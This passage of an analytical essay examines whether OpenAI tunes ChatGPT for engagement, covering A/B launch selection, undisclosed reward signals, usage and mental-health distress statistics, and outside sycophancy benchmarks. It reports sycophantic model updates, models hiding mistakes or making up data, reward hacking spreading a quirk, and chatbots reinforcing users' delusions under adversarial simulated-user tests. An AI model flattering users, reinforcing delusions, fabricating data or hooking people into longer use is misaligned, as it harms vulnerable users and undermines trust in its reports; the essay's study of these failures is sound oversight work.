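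The order of OpenAI's tests could have made this worse. OpenAI first shortlisted the candidates that scored best for intelligence and safety, then compared the finalists on live users. Finalists chosen this way are likely to be similarly useful, so more of the remaining difference between them may lie in their manner. If shortlisting cut U from 0.64 to 0.16 and left P unchanged, the share of pull in the gain would rise from 36 to 69 percent. Careful shortlisting makes the final model better overall, but it also makes the result of the live comparison a less reliable guide to what helps users.

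Small tests also pick up chance differences. If random error adds a variance N, the expected pull falls to P / (U + P + N) of the observed gain. With N = 1 in the original example, an observed gain is on average 50 percent chance, 32 percent usefulness and 18 percent pull. The ratio of pull to usefulness stays the same.

The effect is limited partly because separate tests for sycophancy or excessive follow-up questions can remove candidates that strongly encourage engagement, which is roughly what the Model Behavior team tried to do by hand. A/B selection is also weak compared with training. Choosing one of five candidates conveys at most 2.3 bits, and approving or rejecting a single update conveys one bit, while reinforcement learning scores a vast number of individual replies. A few launches a year may not change a model much. More frequent tests would increase the effect, and in September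 2025 OpenAI acquired Statsig, a company that makes A/B testing software.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows U or P. To estimate them, an investigator would need the return rates of all the candidates, including those OpenAI rejected, and a separate measure of how useful each one was. If the candidates that brought more users back were no better at helping them, that would suggest pull accounted for most of the difference in return rates.

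### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not released these records for the April update. Its account also leaves out:

- the weight of each reward signal before and after the change;
- the definitions of the A/B metrics, including "usage patterns";
- the scores a model had to reach for release;
- the rejected variants and their results.

In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law asked for much of this information, and also asked who had approved the release and how OpenAI had verified its fixes. It wrote that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of the fixes and had not facilitated independent verification.

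OpenAI has since named a few more reward signals. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early A/B tests with live users, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying ones. The A/B results are more convincing because a model can learn to produce replies that a particular grader scores well, and OpenAI does not say in the card whether it used different graders for training and testing. But OpenAI also decided what counted as sycophantic in the A/B tests.

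The same card discloses that user preferences still influenced part of the product. GPT-5 launched with a router, a program that decides which model answers each message, and OpenAI trained it continuously on how often users switched models, which replies they preferred and how often answers were correct. The card doesn't give the weights of these signals.

The most precise disclosure concerned a less serious episode. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality favored replies with such creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets that staff checked. OpenAI applied the reward only when training that personality, which produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses, but the habit spread to other personalities. Later models probably picked it up from training examples that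 earlier ones had written. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 but found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had begun training, so that model had the habit too.

An inspector who learned that a reward applied to only a small part of training could not conclude that its effects were limited to that part. To find the cause, OpenAI staff compared the rewards for replies to the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". They could use the same method to compare replies that end with an invitation to continue and replies that don't. A reward signal that consistently favored the invitations would be evidence of engagement optimization, direct or indirect, even if its name suggested something else.

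OpenAI's more recent system cards are long but focus mainly on other topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on health, hallucinations, alignment and whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. Their headings include mental-health tests with simulated users but do not mention sycophancy, reward signals or engagement. The October card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists another mental-health benchmark. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations without identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and estimated how often it produced disallowed content. The company could use the same method to count flattery or questions that invite further conversation before releasing a model.

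OpenAI has also begun to disclose failures more regularly. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company had described six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data and had set out how it would report such incidents in future. OpenAI's reports describe what models did wrong but not the criteria for launching them.

Meta has published more than OpenAI, including the exact weights on heart reactions, though in research papers rather than release notes. The papers described products that Meta wanted people to use more, so the disclosures did not contradict any promise. No developer that disclaims engagement optimization appears to have published a full list of reward signals with their weights, or its thresholds for releasing a model.

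### Reasons to keep the records private

Developers have commercial reasons for this secrecy. Finding a good mix of rewards takes many expensive experiments, and a rival could copy the result if it were published. Disclosure could also invite manipulation. If users knew exactly how much a thumbs-up counted, organized groups could vote for replies that favored their cause. And if a company published its full sycophancy test, it or its competitors could train models to pass that test without making them less sycophantic in general.

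Published criteria are also easy to misread. A product team may track return rates to catch faults, since a model that crashes or refuses ordinary requests will drive people away. An outsider who saw "seven-day return rate" on a launch checklist might think the company was trying to raise it when the company only used it to detect problems. But the metric can still act as a target if a new model has to match its predecessor's return rate before it can launch. Making the model less flattering might lower that rate, and the requirement would then prevent the improved model from launching.

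These objections are stronger against publishing exact weights and test questions than against describing which measures of use enter training or launch reviews and whether a fall in any of them can stop a release. OpenAI already publishes similar explanations for other risks. The GPT-5 card defines the level of biological capability that calls for extra safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations for assessing high and critical levels. A comparable entry for return rates would give competitors little to copy. OpenAI could share the weights and the results of rejected variants with an auditor bound by confidentiality.

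## OpenAI's published usage figures

OpenAI keeps its launch records private, but it has published a good deal about how people use ChatGPT. Its figures show that established users send more messages than they did at first. This could be because OpenAI built ChatGPT to hold their attention, or simply because ChatGPT became more useful. OpenAI leaves out the measures that would help to separate the two explanations.

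### The September 2025 study

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and academic co-authors, gives the fullest account. It covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. The paper reports that by then 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, which is about 26 per user, or fewer than four a day.

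The study used a language model to classify by purpose a random sample of messages sent on the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. According to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, about three quarters of conversations concerned practical guidance, information or writing. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 72 percent a year later. Only 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 percent were games and role-play.

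These shares are evidence against the idea that ChatGPT is mainly a companion, but they are of little use in judging engagement optimization, because a chatbot can prolong a conversation about recipes as easily as one about loneliness. The classifier reads each message in the context of earlier ones, so if ChatGPT ends a recipe by offering a week's meal plan and the user types "yes", the reply probably counts as a request for practical help. OpenAI could use the same method to count how many messages merely accept an offer from the chatbot, which would be better evidence about engagement optimization than the topics are.

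The study's closest measure of engagement is its charts of daily messages per user, grouped by sign-up date. Orland (2025), in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, identified two periods when long-term users' message rates grew sharply: September to December 2024, when OpenAI launched o1-preview and o1-mini, and April to June 2025, after it launched o3 and o4-mini. Their message rates were flat for the next three months.

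OpenAI attributes the deepening use to "improved models and new use-case discovery", and the timing is consistent with that. But in the spring of 2025 many users were also talking to the version of GPT-4o that Altman considered too sycophantic. Because better reasoning and more flattery reached users in the same months, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed to the increase without results by model version.

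The study also measured quality, using an automated classifier that judged interactions good or bad. PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports that good interactions were four times as common as bad ones by July 2025, up from three times in late 2024. The researchers validated the classifier against users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its judgments are therefore poor evidence on whether ChatGPT is optimized for engagement, because OpenAI itself came to suspect that such ratings had encouraged flattery.

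### OpenAI Signals

In February 2026 OpenAI turned the study into a regular publication called Signals. OpenAI (2026) listed "aggregate adoption and engagement over time" among the things it would measure, and illustrated this with a chart of the share of messages sent by each age group. The first release contained little about engagement in the ordinary sense. According to its guide, every figure in the 16 data files was a share of messages or a rank. None of those figures would have changed if every user had sent twice as many messages from one month to the next, with the same mix of topics and people.

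The third version, from October 26, 2026, is larger. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines its 24 files, which draw on a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. Besides the fall in writing, the work-related share dropped from 51.6 to 32.2 percent, and images and other media rose from 2.0 to 8.8 percent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans and again consists largely of shares and rankings.

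The sample leaves out minors, people who opted out of having their data used for training, and people who deleted their accounts. The last exclusion matters here because anyone who deleted their account after deciding that ChatGPT was taking up too much of their time would be missing from the data.

One Signals article, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 30, 2026), measures how use changes over time. It reports that six months after signing up, people send 50 percent more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI followed 0.1 percent of the accounts created between October 15, 2025 and May 1, 2026 until the end of May. It compared each user's messages in the latest 28 days with those in the account's first 28 days.

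Only people who joined by the end of November could have reached six months by the end of May 2026, so the 50 percent figure is based on people who signed up over about six and a half weeks. They all reached six months between mid-April and the end of May. In April, OpenAI released a new image generator, which OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) credits with a rise in multimedia messages. Some of the increase may therefore reflect what OpenAI launched that spring rather than how long people had been using ChatGPT.

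The result also depends on how OpenAI averaged the users, which its note does not explain. If one person goes from 10 messages to 40 and another from 100 to 70, their combined total stays the same, but the average of their individual ratios is 2.35, an apparent increase of 135 percent. The task count is cumulative, so it cannot fall, even for someone who has almost stopped using ChatGPT.

None of these releases gives session length, the number of days a week people use ChatGPT, or the share who return after a day, a week or a month. They also don't report how notifications or suggested follow-ups affect use, or how use differs between model versions. OpenAI says it watches whether users return, so it has at least some of this information. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (May 2026) inferred "more embedded use" and increasingly recurring tasks from the first-quarter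 data, but did not publish a return rate.

Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used browsing records from a panel of households, 9,481 of which visited ChatGPT's website over ten months. It counted a new session whenever more than an hour passed before someone reopened the same conversation. Such a panel can show how often people visit, but not which version of the model they got or why OpenAI released it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that others cannot re-analyze OpenAI's own figures because the company releases only summary statistics.

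### The identification problem

More detailed totals would not be enough either. Statisticians call a quantity unidentified when different values of it would produce the same data, so that even unlimited data of that kind could not determine it. Published return rates give only R, the sum of usefulness (u) and pull (p) in the earlier formula. A three-point rise in R could come entirely from usefulness or entirely from pull, and counting another hundred million users would only measure the rise more precisely.

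Flat or falling use does not prove that a developer isn't optimizing for engagement, because optimization can fail, as it did with Meta's twelfth character model. Other things also affect use. The months when established ChatGPT users' message rates stayed flat include the summer holidays of many schools and universities, and people under 26 sent almost half of the adult messages in the study.

Average use can also change because the mix of users changes. In data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that overall trends reflected differences between people who had joined at different times, not changes in how individuals used the product. If enough casual users joined a chatbot, its average use could fall even as every existing user found it harder to stop using.

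Short sessions are also inconclusive evidence about whether a company optimizes for engagement. Someone who uses a chatbot for 25 minutes on two days a week might, after an update, open it every day for six minutes. Their weekly time would fall from 50 minutes to 42, but their active days would rise from two to seven, which a company optimizing for daily returns would welcome.

### Two invented firms

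Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each have a million users, 40 percent of whom return within a week. Alder releases whichever update helps people complete the most tasks, as judged by independent graders. Birch adds conversational hooks, such as ending an answer with "there's one mistake almost everyone makes here, want to hear it?", and releases whichever update brings the most people back. Each firm launches three updates, and each update raises the return rate by two percentage points.

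Both firms can now report deepening use, with returns up from 40 to 46 percent. Their other published totals can match too. Alder's users send more messages because they bring new problems, while Birch's users do so because they answer the hooks. If the hooks suggest new subjects, Birch's users will also try more kinds of task.

The records of the first round of tests look different. Before it, users of both firms completed 60 percent of their tasks.

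| Version tested | Users returning within a week | Tasks completed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: clearer instructions | 42% | 66% | Released |
| Alder: hook at the end | 44% | 60% | Rejected |
| Birch: clearer instructions | 41% | 66% | Rejected |
| Birch: hook at the end | 42% | 60% | Released |

Alder's released version improved both measures, so an investigator who saw only that row could not tell which improvement the firm cared about. Comparing it with the rejected version shows that Alder put completed tasks first, because it gave up two points of returns to get more of them. Birch gave up six points of completed tasks for one point of returns.

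Publishing the overall rate of completed tasks would help less than it seems, because Birch's rate might rise for an unrelated reason, such as a better underlying model, and hide the effect of its selection. Even with full records, many launches would be uninformative because the same candidate would win on both measures. An investigator needs launches where a different candidate won on each measure, and enough of them to rule out other explanations. Birch might have rejected the clearer version once because it cost too much to run. If it chose the version with more returns in all ten of ten such launches, cost would be a much less convincing explanation.

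### Do people return to what helps them?

Developers can reply that Birch would not prosper for long. Users decide afresh whether to come back, often after finding out whether the last answer worked. Someone whose code failed has a reason to try a competitor, and switching is easy. A return is therefore better evidence of value than an immediate click or thumbs-up. This is the best argument for watching return rates, and it has some academic support. *System-2 Recommenders*, a 2024 paper by Arpit Agarwal and three co-authors, proposes that recommendation systems should infer how much people benefit from whether they come back in the long run. It argues that impulsive use may bring people back for a while but will not last.

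ChatGPT's mostly practical uses and the increases in use around major model launches fit this argument. But research on social media gives reason to doubt that people return only to what they value. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song temporarily paid people to use social media less. These participants continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habit. Giving other participants a tool to limit their own future screen time also substantially reduced their use. Using a model fitted to these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

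That figure should not be applied to chatbots, because people often open ChatGPT with a task in mind, whereas a feed supplies endless posts to someone who may have wanted nothing in particular. Even for social media, the estimate attributes less than a third of use to self-control problems. But it does show that people can return to a product regularly and still want to use it less.

People can also choose things they would not endorse on reflection. Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts chosen by the platform's engagement-based ranking and posts from a chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they did not prefer the ranked political posts, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side. An average rating can therefore be favorable even when users rate one kind of content worse.

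Such a gap can arise without bad intentions. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modeled a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy but which can observe only their behavior. If people sometimes act on impulse, the platform can mistake impulsive use for satisfaction and supply more of what triggers the impulses. OpenAI had a version of this problem with HH, the GPT-4o update it withdrew. If it had treated the return rate as proof of usefulness, it would have had no reason to withdraw the update.

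### Data that could separate the explanations

A developer could test whether a feature helps users by removing it for a randomly chosen group. OpenAI might, for example, remove suggested follow-ups for three months and compare that group with everyone else. If fewer people in the group returned but they completed just as many of the tasks they brought, the suggestions were probably increasing use without much benefit. If they also completed fewer tasks, the suggestions were helping. The same test would work for notifications, memory or the habit of ending answers with a question.

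Habits take time to form and fade, so short tests can mislead. A long-run holdout group, which keeps an older version of the product for months while other users receive each update, would show the combined effect of many small changes. About 38,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a one-percentage-point difference from a return rate of 40 percent, using the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real difference). For a product with a billion users, that is roughly one in 26,000. OpenAI would still have to give the holdout group urgent safety fixes, which would make the comparison slightly less precise.

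Neither experiment would show whether people were glad of the extra use. To find out, a company could ask users about randomly chosen conversations a week or a month later, including whether the time had been well spent and whether they would like to use the chatbot more, less or about the same. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was improving how it measured usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Signals does not report the results of any such measurement.

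These surveys would have to reach people who had stopped using the product, since those who remain are likely to think better of it. Users can also be wrong about what is good for them, and someone a chatbot has flattered for months may sincerely call the time well spent. Users' later judgments are therefore most useful alongside a measure that does not depend on their opinion, such as whether the chatbot's code ran.

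A company could publish all of this as group averages without releasing a single message. But it could run a dozen experiments and publish only the three with the most flattering results. To prevent that, it would have to announce each experiment and the measures it planned to report before the first results came in.

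## OpenAI's estimates of mental-health distress among users

OpenAI has also estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress. The estimates are relevant to engagement because a chatbot that kept people talking by agreeing with them might also reinforce their delusions or deepen a lonely person's attachment to it. But a high rate of distress is only weak evidence against OpenAI's claim that it doesn't optimize for engagement, and a falling rate is only weak evidence for it. Distress has many causes besides chatbots, and the conditions OpenAI counted are so rare that small measurement errors can change the estimates severalfold.

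### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI published the estimates on October 27, 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, a post about an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The estimates cover psychosis (losing touch with reality) and mania (an abnormally elevated, restless state); suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

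| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Score on hard tests, August and October models | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

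Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the user shares into numbers of people. Out of 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million show signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million show signs of heightened attachment. The groups overlap, so these numbers can't be added up. The suicide-related share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the suicide-related share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

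To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing how each condition appears in conversation and how the model should reply. It then used them to measure live traffic. The post does not include the taxonomies, the sample size or the detection system's error rates. According to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for the Observer newspaper, even members of OpenAI's expert council on well-being did not know how the company had reached the psychosis figure.

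In July 2025, the average user sent about 26 messages a week. At that rate, 0.01 percent of messages would be roughly four for each user whom OpenAI counted as showing signs of psychosis or mania. That is too few for a clinician to diagnose anyone, and OpenAI claims only "possible signs".

OpenAI's reported falls in undesired replies in live traffic compare the October update with the version of GPT-5 released on August 15. OpenAI gives only the relative change. A 65 percent fall could take the rate of undesired replies from 20 percent to 7 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, and the number of people still getting a bad answer would be very different in each case.

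Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared the new model with GPT-4o. The declines they found therefore have a different baseline from those in live traffic, which were measured against the August version of GPT-5. The raters belonged to a network whose members had also written ideal replies and advised OpenAI on its approach, so they were not fully independent of the standard they applied.

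Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI calls this reliability "fair" but does not give the share of replies that clinicians approved, which is needed to estimate how often they would have agreed by chance. If they approved half of all replies, chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, and 74 percent, the middle of the reported range, would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If they approved 80 percent, chance alone would produce 68 percent agreement, and 74 percent would be less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

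### Scores on deliberately hard tests

The scores in the last row of the table come from more than 1,000 test conversations for each condition. OpenAI says in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that language models graded the replies and that staff built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

The 91 percent score on suicide and self-harm comes from conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, and a reply can fail for reasons other than leaving out a helpline. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* misread the score as meaning that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9 percent of the time.

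If 1 percent of real conversations about suicide were as hard as those in the test, and the model failed on 9 percent of these and 0.1 percent of the rest, its overall failure rate would be about 0.19 percent. The true rate could be much higher than in this hypothetical example, because a test built from known failures may omit kinds of failure that nobody at OpenAI has noticed.

Building a test from an old model's failures also exaggerates the next model's improvement. If two models each fail on a random 2 percent of conversations, and the test contains only conversations where the old model failed, the old model scores zero and the new one scores 98 percent, although neither is safer. OpenAI's tests were less extreme, since the August model passed some cases in every set. But failures in the tests fell by 89 percent for psychosis and mania and by 94 percent for emotional reliance, compared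 with 65 and 80 percent in live traffic. For suicide and self-harm, test failures fell by 61 percent, slightly less than in live traffic, so case selection does not explain every difference.

The live-traffic figures are therefore the better measure of how much ChatGPT changed for its users. But they still depend on OpenAI's own judgment of what a good reply is, and OpenAI had trained the model to meet that same standard.

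### Counting rare conditions

In a footnote, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Whether this happens depends partly on the detector's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag). OpenAI has published neither, so the error rates below are illustrative.

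Take a million weekly users, of whom 0.07 percent, or 700, really do show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity finds 630 of them. If its specificity is 99.9 percent, it also flags one in every thousand of the other 999,300 users, which adds about 999 false alarms. In total it flags 1,629 people, or 0.16 percent of users, and only 39 percent of the flags are right. Small changes in specificity move both results a long way:

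| Specificity | Share of users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.07% | 86% |
| 99.95% | 0.11% | 56% |
| 99.9% | 0.16% | 39% |
| 99.8% | 0.26% | 24% |
| 99.5% | 0.56% | 11% |

Every row describes the same million people. If an adjustment to the detector lowered its specificity from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, the flagged share would rise by about 60 percent without any change in anyone's health. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 90 to 80 percent would reduce the flagged share only from 0.163 to 0.156 percent.

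Someone who knows the error rates can work backward from the flagged share to the true one:

true share = (F − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

where F is the flagged share, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. If OpenAI's 0.07 percent is a raw count of flags and sensitivity is 90 percent, a specificity of 99.99 percent gives a true share of 0.067 percent. At 99.95 percent, the true share is only 0.022 percent, and at 99.93 percent every flag could be false. The figure could also be too low. A detector that raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases would report 0.07 percent when the truth was 0.14. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected its estimates for such errors.

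It could answer part of this question with little work. If clinicians read 400 randomly chosen flagged cases and found that 39 percent were correctly flagged, the margin of error would be about five points. Missed cases are harder to count. In the example above, the detector misses 70 people in a million, so reviewers would have to check about 14,000 unflagged users, on average, to find one.

Engagement can distort the count of distressed users. Suppose OpenAI counts a user if its detector flags any of their messages, and each harmless message has the same small chance of a false alarm. To reach 99.9 percent specificity for someone who sends 26 messages a week, the detector can wrongly flag only about one message in 26,000. At that rate, someone who sends 260 messages a week has a 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, which is ten times as high. The count would therefore rise or fall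 with how much healthy people used the chatbot, even if the true number of distressed users stayed the same.

### Reports that can be compared over time

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI and left in late 2024, responded to the figures the next day in a New York Times essay. In *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*, Tangermann quotes him calling the release a "great first step" but objecting that it came "without comparison to rates from the past few months", so readers could not tell whether distress was becoming more or less common. In *Moral hazard*, a syndicated version of the essay in DT Next, Adler asks for regular, perhaps quarterly, reports on mental-health risks and points out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data this way.

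A regular schedule would also make it harder for a company to publish only when the results are good. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an earlier post in which Adler wrote that AI companies tend to share information suggesting they are "on top of mental health impacts". The October estimates fit this description, since OpenAI published them alongside news of a large improvement.

OpenAI may have had little historical data to offer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that while ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions in 2025, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations. But OpenAI could have run its new detector on any older conversations it still held. It had already compared live replies from its August and October models, so it probably had some suitable data from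 August.

OpenAI warned in the same post that its estimates might "change materially" and that future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones, because its taxonomies and tools evolve. The warning is fair, since keeping a poor detector just for consistency would be a mistake. The standard remedy is to run the old and new methods side by side for one period. If the old detector gives 0.07 percent and the new one 0.10 percent for the same conversations, readers know that the difference comes from the method. OpenAI did something similar for its hard tests when it ran the new ones on the August model as well.

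OpenAI does not appear to have updated the three user shares in 2026. Its February post, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), put weekly users at more than 900 million and described new tests with simulated conversations, but gave no new estimate of distress. Its May post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reported that safe replies had improved by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave neither the starting level nor a new estimate of the share of users or messages showing distress. According to the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI told the Observer that its 2025 estimates were uncertain and might change significantly.

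On October 7, 2026, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, mentions no rates of distress but does include time spent, which Signals leaves out. Teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2 percent used ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of those chats would have ended anyway, so the reminder's effect is unknown without a comparison group that did not see it.

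The same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported testing how well ChatGPT recognizes teenagers in trouble. It used more than a dozen accounts and found that alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that the testers might have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. The tests show one way for outsiders to check how sensitive OpenAI's detection is, by staging known cases and counting how many it catches. They do not show that the 2025 estimates are too low, because the alert system may differ from the detector behind those estimates.

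No other large developer appears to publish regular estimates of how many of its users are in distress. Anthropic comes closest with its studies of Claude conversations, though Futurism noted that one of them measures the potential for users to lose independent judgment rather than confirmed harm.

### Distress, causes and the developer's aims

Even accurate figures would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because many people have these conditions without using a chatbot. Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6 percent of American adults under 26 seriously considered suicide in 2024. A New York Times passage in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* mentions studies suggesting that 5 to 15 percent of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

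Such rates are not a usable baseline because they cover a year or describe a lasting tendency, while OpenAI counted what people typed in a single week. Comparing ChatGPT users with non-users would not help much either, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already lonely or unwell.

Changes in the measured rate over time are also ambiguous. If ChatGPT began answering suicidal users with more care, more of them might confide in it, which would raise the rate. Distressed users might switch to a competitor if ChatGPT's replies became colder, which would lower the rate even if no one felt better.

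OpenAI could separate the effect of the model from these explanations by running an A/B test during an ordinary launch. The test would compare how many people with no earlier signs of distress developed them under each version. Detecting a rise from 0.07 to 0.08 percent with the usual statistical standards would require about 1.2 million people per group, even with a perfect detector. With the detector in the first example (90 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity), it would require about 3.2 million per group. No academic team could recruit so many people, but they would be less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. The experiment would need to stop early if one version was clearly doing harm.

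That would measure a model's effect on its users, not OpenAI's reasons for training or choosing it. A developer could try to get users to return daily while training its model to handle the rare emergencies well. Of the three groups, the 0.15 percent of users with heightened attachment are the most relevant to engagement, but their number could also fall while everyone else returned more often.

A chatbot can score well on OpenAI's standard for emotional reliance while still ending its replies with the kind of question that an engagement reward might favor. One of OpenAI's examples of a good reply answers a user who prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The reply encourages human contact, then ends by asking what makes conversations with ChatGPT feel easier or better. Platformer objected that this invites the user to keep talking and to compliment the chatbot. A counselor might ask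 the same question to learn what is missing from someone's friendships.

### The leaked document on life advice

On November 29, 2026, the New York Times reported on a much larger group of conversations, described in an internal document that an OpenAI employee had given it. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, reports the document's main finding that about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations ask for life advice and nearly half of these concern relationships and other interpersonal problems.

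Detection errors matter far less when the true share is 15 percent. With the same illustrative detector, more than 99 percent of the flags would be correct, and a drop in specificity from 99.9 to 99.8 percent would raise the flagged share by less than 0.1 percentage points. The definition of life advice matters much more. OpenAI's September 2025 study classed only 1.9 percent of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, whereas the leaked figures imply that about 7 percent of conversations concern interpersonal problems.

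Part of the gap could arise because one source counts messages and the other counts conversations. But that would explain the whole gap only if conversations about relationships were about a quarter as long as the others, which seems unlikely. People may have started asking for more relationship advice since mid-2025, or the study may have classified many of these requests as practical guidance. In either case, an outsider who relied on the published figure could have underestimated how often ChatGPT advises people on their personal lives.

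The document is also more critical than OpenAI's public posts. According to Faisal, the company's model behavior team warned that when giving relationship advice, ChatGPT could heighten a user's emotions, start analyzing before it had enough context, and give definite answers to questions such as "Will he love me again?" OpenAI told the Times that it was working with mental-health experts on a test of how new versions handle difficult questions about relationships.

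These faults can occur without a crisis, so a count of cases of psychosis or suicidal planning would miss most of them. They might also lead people to return, since a worried user may want another confident answer. But a model can be overconfident simply because raters preferred decisive replies. The reported warnings are about the advice itself and do not link it to a reward signal or to a decision about which model to launch.

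## Outside tests of sycophancy and delusion reinforcement

OpenAI sets its own standard for a good reply to a distressed user, then grades its own models against it. Outsiders can test the same models against a different standard because they need only the replies. Since 2025, researchers have built several black-box tests of sycophancy and of delusion reinforcement, which means affirming or elaborating on a user's distressing or grandiose false beliefs.

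### Scripts, simulated users and replayed conversations

The simplest tests send a model fixed prompts. ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Myra Cheng and colleagues, measures social sycophancy, which is flattery of people's conduct and self-image rather than agreement with their factual mistakes. Part of it uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post is paired with one that tells a similar story with the moral positions reversed (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*). A model that sides with one writer may be right, so the test checks whether it sides with both, which would mean it is agreeing with whoever asks.

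Delusions tend to build up over a conversation, so Spiral-Bench, which the AI researcher Sam Paech released in 2025, tests chatbots over 20 turns rather than on a single reply. A language model plays the user, starting from one of 30 opening messages on themes such as mania, conspiracies and AI consciousness. It has instructions to be trusting and to let itself be led into delusional thinking, but not to start it. GPT-5 then marks each of the chatbot's replies for nine behaviors, including pushback, escalation and delusion reinforcement. In the first results, according to The Decoder, GPT-5 was also one of the top scorers. It and OpenAI's o3 scored above 86 points for safety, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

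*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users based on clinical descriptions. Each user combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. The 30 users talked to each chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and tried to provoke a failure, stopping once it judged that it had succeeded. The scores therefore measure how well a chatbot withstands deliberate pressure rather than how often it fails ordinary users.

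Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, with 1.02 on a scale from 1 (no concerning behavior) to 10. GPT-5 was second with 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI, which makes Grok. Scores worsened as conversations went on, fastest when the simulated user was manic or psychotic.

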